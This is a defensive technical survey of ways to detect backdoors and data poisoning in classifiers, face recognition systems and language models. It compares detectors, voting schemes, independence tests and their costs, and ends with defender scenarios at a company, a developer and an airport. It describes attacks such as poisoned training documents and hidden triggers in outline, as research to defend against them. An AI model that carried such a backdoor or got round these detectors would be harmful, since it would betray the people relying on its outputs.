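### What a defender can check

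The training data is the most important thing to compare, and often the hardest, because many developers don't publish their sources. When they do, a defender can look for collections that both models used, though datasets with different names may come from the same web crawl. The defender can also ask whether the models share a pretrained encoder, a base model or a teacher.

Choosing models from two suppliers gives limited assurance that they are independent. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, two from the same company agreed on their errors only 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for other characteristics. In the smaller set, the difference was 2.2 points. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship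 between the two.

A defender can check whether two models are independent without access to their weights, by giving both models difficult questions and counting identical errors. Nearly complete agreement is a reason to suspect a common origin. Moderate agreement doesn't rule out a common origin or show that the models were trained on separate data.

A defender who has both models' weights can look for a common origin more directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every related pair. They worked even when one model had been extensively fine-tuned, and another version can find individual shared components in models with different architectures. But the tests are designed to be valid whatever data the models were trained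 on, so they don't reveal shared data, and two models can pass as independent even if both were trained on the same poisoned documents.

A difference in architecture is easy to verify but gives little protection against poisoned data. The attack by Hu and colleagues didn't require knowledge of the architecture. Different architectures may still prevent some accidental similarities, and they make a copied backdoor in the weights less likely, because the attacker can't simply paste the same changes into both networks.

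None of these checks can prove independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. Backdoors add a difficulty, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can run two models on millions of ordinary inputs without learning whether both respond to it.

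### Adding a third model

A third model helps identify the suspect and also lets the defender accept the majority's answer. Gao and colleagues consider this kind of voting more practical than developing every important model in-house.

The effect on security depends on the voting rule. The table again uses a 5% risk per model. Either the models share no data, or 80% of the risk comes from data they all share. The last column assumes that each model is wrong about a different 5% of ordinary inputs.

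| Rule for accepting an answer | Attacker controls enough models, independent | The same with 80% shared | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models agree | 0.25% | 4.01% | 10% |
| At least two of three agree | 0.73% | 4.03% | 0% |
| All three agree | 0.01% | 4.00% | 15% |

A majority of three is easier to attack than a pair that must agree, because the attacker can succeed by compromising any two of the three models, but the system can keep working when one model is wrong. Requiring all three to agree is much safer if the models are independent, but it flags more ordinary inputs. If most of the risk comes from shared data, a third model hardly changes the attacker's chances under either rule unless it comes from a different source.

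Voting can also be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, so that answer often won the vote.

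A defender who trains the models can train each one on separate data. Deep Partition Aggregation, one of the methods reviewed in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), divides the training set into parts that don't overlap, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote. Each poisoned example can then affect only one classifier. If 50 classifiers vote 40 to 10 for "stop sign", an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to produce a tie. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) instead trains a classifier for each person or company that supplied data, so that the others can outvote one trained on a malicious supplier's data.

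Dividing the data at random spreads the poison thinly. If an attacker posts 250 poisoned documents and the data is split among ten language models, each model gets about 25. Even 100 weren't enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but an attacker could post more. Dividing the data by contributor puts all of one attacker's poison in one classifier's share. That classifier will probably learn the backdoor, but it has only one vote. This protection disappears if the attacker supplies data under several names. Both methods also give each model less data, which is a serious loss for a large language model or a face recognition network that needs hundreds of thousands of photographs.

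## What each approach requires, costs and can decide

Only a defender who has the training data can divide it among several models, and most buyers don't have it. Many other detectors also require access that a defender may lack, which makes them unusable however accurate they are. Unnervik and colleagues compare eleven detectors, including their own, by whether each needs training data, clean data, clean reference networks and white-box access.

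Most of their entries agree with the original papers, but a yes or no can leave out a lot. They list MNTD as needing clean networks, but half of its shadow models have to be backdoored, and the defender usually has to train all of them. They list DeepInspect as needing white-box access and no clean data, although its title calls it a black-box framework and the FeatureRE paper includes it among the detectors that need a clean set. The entry for model pairing correctly includes clean data, since fitting the translator required about 13,000 clean face images.

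The table below covers more methods and adds what each one gives the defender.

| Method | What it judges, and when | Training data | Clean data | White-box access | Other models | Backdoors covered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training examples, before use | Yes | No | Yes | None | Those whose poison forms a large enough separate cluster | Poisoned examples, target class |
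| Spectral signatures | Training examples, before use | Yes | No | Yes | None | Those whose poison stands out in the activations | Examples to remove, no verdict |
| Linear probe | Prompts, at run time | No | A few example texts | Yes | None | Those that shift activations along the probe's direction | Score for each prompt |
| Neural Cleanse | Model, before use | No | Small set | Yes | None | Small patches; one-to-one only if the defender searches all pairs | Verdict, trigger, target class |
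| FeatureRE, UNICORN | Model, before use | No | Small set | Yes | None | Mainly all-to-one, including warps and filters | Verdict, trigger, target class |
| BAN | Model, before use | No | Small labelled set | Yes | None | Mainly all-to-one, including triggers that vary by image | Verdict, target class |
| DeBackdoor | Model, before use | No | A few images | No, but class scores | None | Both kinds, if the search includes the trigger type | Verdict, trigger, target class |
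| MNTD | Model, before use | No | Small labelled set | No, but class scores | Thousands, clean and backdoored | Those resembling the shadow models' backdoors | Score for the model |
| Weight classifier | Model, before use | No | No | Yes | About 50, clean and backdoored | Those resembling the example models' backdoors | Score for the model |
| Activation Difference Lens | Model, before use | No | Ordinary text | Yes | The base model | Those that leave a strong trace on unrelated text | Description of what fine-tuning added |
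| STRIP | Inputs, at run time | No | Small set | No, but class scores | None | All-to-one | Flag for each input |
| Second classifier on the suspect's features | Inputs, at run time | No | Thousands of labelled images | Yes, to the features | One, trained by the defender | Most triggers tested, but few photo filters | Flag for each input |
| Watch the Weights | Inputs, at run time | No | Ordinary conversations | Yes | The base model | Those added during fine-tuning | Flag for each input |
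| CleanGen | Tokens, at run time | No | No | No, but token probabilities | One without the same backdoor | Those that add unusual text | Replaced tokens, no verdict |
| Model pairing | Inputs, at run time | No | Unlabelled faces | No, but embeddings | One for the same task, clean or not | Tested on one-to-one only | Flag for each input, clues to the two people |

### Paying once or paying for every input

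Researchers disagree about whether inspecting a whole model or checking its inputs is more efficient. *ArcGen* (2025) favours inspecting the model because this avoids the delay of checking inputs, and Qiu and colleagues point out that the user has to run such an inspection only once. *TED++* describes input checks as the computationally efficient choice. Either view can be right, depending on how many inputs the model will process.

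Take Neural Cleanse's full search of the YouTube Face network, which took 5.2 hours, or 18,720 seconds. Suppose that a second network would add 10 milliseconds for every photograph. The pair has used as much computing time as the scan after

18,720 / 0.01 = 1,872,000 photographs

The 10-millisecond figure is illustrative, and the number of photographs is inversely proportional to it. The table assumes an airport that processes 10,000 photographs a day.

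| Scan of the YouTube Face network | Scanning time | Photographs until a pair costs as much | Time at the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, stopping most searches early | 1.3 hours | 468,000 | 47 days |
| All-to-one, full search | 5.2 hours | 1.87 million | 187 days |
| One-to-one, every pair of people | 278 days | 2.4 billion | about 660 years |

The scan takes less computation in the long run for all-to-one backdoors, but the pair takes less over any realistic period of use for one-to-one backdoors among more than a thousand people. A door lock that sees 20 faces a day would take about 256 years to reach even the 1.87 million faces. If the supplier sends a new version every month, the user has to repeat the scan each time, whereas refitting a translator takes seconds.

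Reviewing the false alarms from comparing two models takes longer than running the comparison. At a 1% false alarm rate, 1.87 million harmless photographs produce about 18,720 alarms. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 156 hours, 30 times the computing time.

A scan through an online service also costs money per query. Popovic and colleagues ran DeBackdoor for 10,000 steps with 32 images per step, or at least 320,000 predictions for each class and trigger type. For 43 traffic signs, that is 13.8 million predictions, which would cost nearly $14,000 per trigger type at an assumed price of one dollar per thousand. On their own graphics processor, a patch search took about a minute per class for the larger networks.

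### Tests that put several detectors side by side

Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which both did badly, and ABS. ABS is based on the assumption that one neuron or a small group carries the backdoor. It changes the activation of one neuron at a time, picks the ten neurons that most suspiciously raise the score of some class, and reconstructs a trigger for each. It flags the network if any of these triggers works on more than 88% of clean images. When Qiu and colleagues poisoned 11% of the training images, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, but ABS missed it. They suspect that the backdoor had spread over many neurons.

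ABS also failed when half of the images were poisoned but no weight could move more than 0.01 from its value in a clean network. In two of the four comparisons, the clean network looked more suspicious than the backdoored one.

TrojAI tested far more models and hid its test models from the competitors. Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Weight analysis was faster and did best on smaller models when the defender had reference models for comparison. With either approach, each team had to do significant work to adapt its detector between images and text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detectors obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

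The competition scored probabilities as well as rankings. In round 16, Huster and colleagues' weight classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and assigning every model a 50% probability would also score 0.69. The classifier often ranked a backdoored model above a clean one, but its probabilities, which a buyer with only one model needs, were no more useful than a constant guess.

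*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences in 11,492 evaluations, varying the dataset, the network and the share of poisoned data. Most of these defences try to remove a backdoor rather than detect whether there is one, so the benchmark is less useful for choosing a detector than its size suggests.

Popovic and colleagues compare detectors that classify whole models, at false alarm rates of at most 5%. The comparison includes three that need white-box access: ANP, which perturbs neurons and checks for abnormal outputs; FreeEagle, which checks for anomalies in activations it generates for each class; and DF-TND, which is related to Neural Cleanse but can work without clean images. The percentages below are averages over four combinations of dataset and network. The last column also averages over patch, blend and filter triggers.

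| Detector | All-to-one patch | All-to-one blend | All-to-one filter | One-to-one, all three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 87% | 82% | 30% | 11% |
| STRIP, adapted to judge models | 78% | 51% | 15% | 4% |
| ABS | 58% | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| ANP | 91% | 83% | 69% | 40% |
| DF-TND | 26% | 16% | 30% | 14% |
| FreeEagle | 98% | 85% | 91% | 76% |
| DeBackdoor | 100% | 97% | 98% | 94% |

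Every detector except DeBackdoor was much worse at finding one-to-one backdoors than all-to-one patches. STRIP's 4% is no better than flagging models at random. The inventors of the two best detectors, DeBackdoor and FreeEagle, produced these results themselves, as Popovic and colleagues took most of the other detectors' results from the paper that introduced FreeEagle. The weakness on one-to-one backdoors is more credible than the exact ranking because other papers also found it in STRIP and Neural Cleanse.

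### A shared test with reference models

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing one-model and comparison methods together. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer, sends a training company a clean dataset and exact instructions, and checks the network that comes back. The attacker adds a whole category of unrelated pictures to one class, such as flowers labelled "truck", rather than adding a pattern to existing images.

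The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks itself, following the same instructions. It then works as follows:

1. Run the suspect and each clean network on the same test images.
2. For each image, compute the cosine distance between the two networks' class scores. Use the standard deviation of these distances as the distance between the networks.
3. Take the suspect's median distance from the clean networks as its score.
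4. Flag the suspect if the score is above the threshold that best separates the authority's own clean and backdoored networks.

Youden's J measures how well a detector works. It is the share of backdoored networks caught plus the share of clean networks passed as clean, minus 1. A perfect detector has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. With 14 networks of each kind, a J of 0.86 means two mistakes in 28.

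Berta and colleagues also used the same procedure to test ModelDiff, an existing measure of how similar two models are. The other detectors in the table examine the suspect alone. K-Arm searches for small triggers, SCALE-UP checks whether predictions stay the same when pixel brightness changes, and SODA analyses how neurons influence the answer. "Hardened" networks were trained on images altered to fool them, at the milder of two settings. Where a detector had several versions, the table gives the best result in each column.

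| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hardened | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with clean networks, on test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DF-TND | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| EX-RAY | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | – | – |

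Comparison clearly detects backdoors better here, but it uses much more information. The authority has the clean training data, the full instructions and 28 other networks, while K-Arm searches for a small trigger that doesn't exist here. Berta and colleagues also chose their distance measure after trying many combinations on some of the same networks, although it did well on three other architectures too. The authority learns only whether the company poisoned this order, so a dishonest company could poison only the orders of customers it wanted to attack.

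None of these evaluations includes model pairing, CleanGen or Fu and colleagues' second classifier. In TrojAI, the weight classifier subtracts the weights of a shared original model, and some defences in BackdoorBench use an additional model to remove a backdoor, but neither compares two models' answers to a live input. So there is no direct evidence that comparing two models detects backdoors better or worse than a good scan.

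### Why published accuracies don't give a ranking

Results for the same detector vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing in the MNTD paper, caught nearly every backdoored network in the BAN paper, and missed most of them in tests by Qiu and colleagues. The papers used different networks and training settings, and the teams may also have differed in how carefully they ran a rival's code. Popovic and colleagues note that the code for many papers is unpublished or unmaintained, and Wu and colleagues warn that limited comparisons can lead to false conclusions.

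Error rates for different kinds of detectors measure different things. If a scan misses 5% of backdoored models, those models go into use with their backdoors undetected, whereas a defender using a pair that misses 5% of triggered photographs may still catch the attacker on another attempt. When a scan wrongly flags a model, the buyer may lose the model, while a photograph wrongly flagged by a pair takes up half a minute of an officer's time.

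### A company that trains on collected data

A company that buys labelled photographs of traffic signs from many contractors and trains its own network has more options than the other two defenders. It can run activation clustering or SPECTRE on the training set, trace suspicious examples to a contractor, and retrain without them. It can then scan the finished network, as the other defenders can.

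The scan needs clean images, and the company can't assume that those in its suspect data are clean. But a trusted employee could check a small sample by hand. BAN's tests on CIFAR-10 used 500 images, or 1% of the training set, and checking that many at 10 seconds each would take less than an hour and a half.

Using both kinds of check makes sense because they fail in different cases. Activation clustering can miss a backdoor made with a small amount of poisoned data and a faint blended trigger, but Neural Cleanse often found this kind of backdoor in the BAN paper's tests. Clustering can also expose a one-to-one backdoor without searching every pair of classes.

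A small amount of poison designed to blend in with clean examples remains a problem, especially if its trigger works for only one source class. The company also can't find a backdoor in a downloaded encoder by inspecting its own photographs. A second network would help more against poison if the company split the photographs by contractor.

### A developer who downloads a classifier

A developer who downloads a traffic sign classifier has the weights but not the training data, so they can't use methods that inspect the data. MNTD and the weight classifier are impractical for checking a single model. BAN, Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor are practical, and the first two take minutes on a small network. If the developer also has the base model, they can compare weights or activations, but the evidence for those methods comes mostly from language models.

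The 43 signs give 43 × 42 = 1,806 one-to-one pairs. At DeBackdoor's speed of about 60 seconds per patch search, searching them all would take about 30 hours for patches alone. That is tolerable for a network that will steer a car, but searching every pair would take too long for a network with thousands of classes.

A second classifier from another source would allow the developer to combine a scan with a pair:

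1. Before use, scan both networks separately.
2. At run time, run both on every sign and set aside the photographs on which they disagree.
3. Treat the two answers as the possible source and target classes, and search both networks for a trigger that links this pair.

If one network outputs "stop" and the other "speed limit", step 3 takes at most a few minutes instead of 30 hours. The developer could also cut the sticker out of the photograph and paste it onto clean stop signs. If only one network's outputs then change, that network probably has the backdoor. If both networks' outputs change, the sticker may be a natural trigger or a shared backdoor.

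The scan in step 1 can find a patch that both networks learned from the same poisoned data, which a comparison of their answers would miss. The comparison in step 2 can expose a type of trigger that the scan doesn't cover. Both checks miss a backdoor if the networks share it and the scan can't find its trigger. The papers that introduced these detectors don't test the combination, so its error rates are unknown. An attack could also succeed at the first sign with the trigger, before anyone investigates, unless the car responds safely when the networks disagree, for example by slowing down.

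### An airport that buys face recognition through an API

An airport that rents face recognition as an online service can't inspect the model's weights or compute its gradients. STRIP, MNTD and DeBackdoor work without them but need class scores, which an open-set system doesn't have. If the service returns embeddings, model pairing is the only method in the table that would work without changes. To use it, the airport needs a second service or a network of its own, clean photographs from its cameras to set the threshold, and officers to deal with the alarms.

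If the service returns only "match" or "no match", the airport can fall back on having two services confirm each traveller's claimed identity separately.

The provider may also replace the network behind the API without telling anyone. A verdict on the old network wouldn't apply to the new one, and a translator fitted to the old embeddings might stop working. If it did, the airport would probably see a sudden rise in alarms. The airport should ask for notice of updates and refit the translator after each one.

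A scan could still help if the provider let an independent inspector examine the weights. Scanning an open-set network is usually difficult because it has no list of targets, but for a staff entrance used by 50 people, the inspector could check those 50, since an attacker gains nothing by impersonating someone without access. At Neural Cleanse's 14.6 seconds per target, an adapted search that moved embeddings towards each of the 50 would take about 12 minutes. It would cover only all-to-one backdoors, because the impostor could be anybody.

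An alarm from the pair of models would also remove that obstacle, because it supplies a photograph and often two candidate identities. The inspector could then search for a trigger that links those two people. Without an alarm, the airport has no practical way to find a one-to-one backdoor, and a backdoor that is deliberately weak or shared by both models may never raise an alarm.
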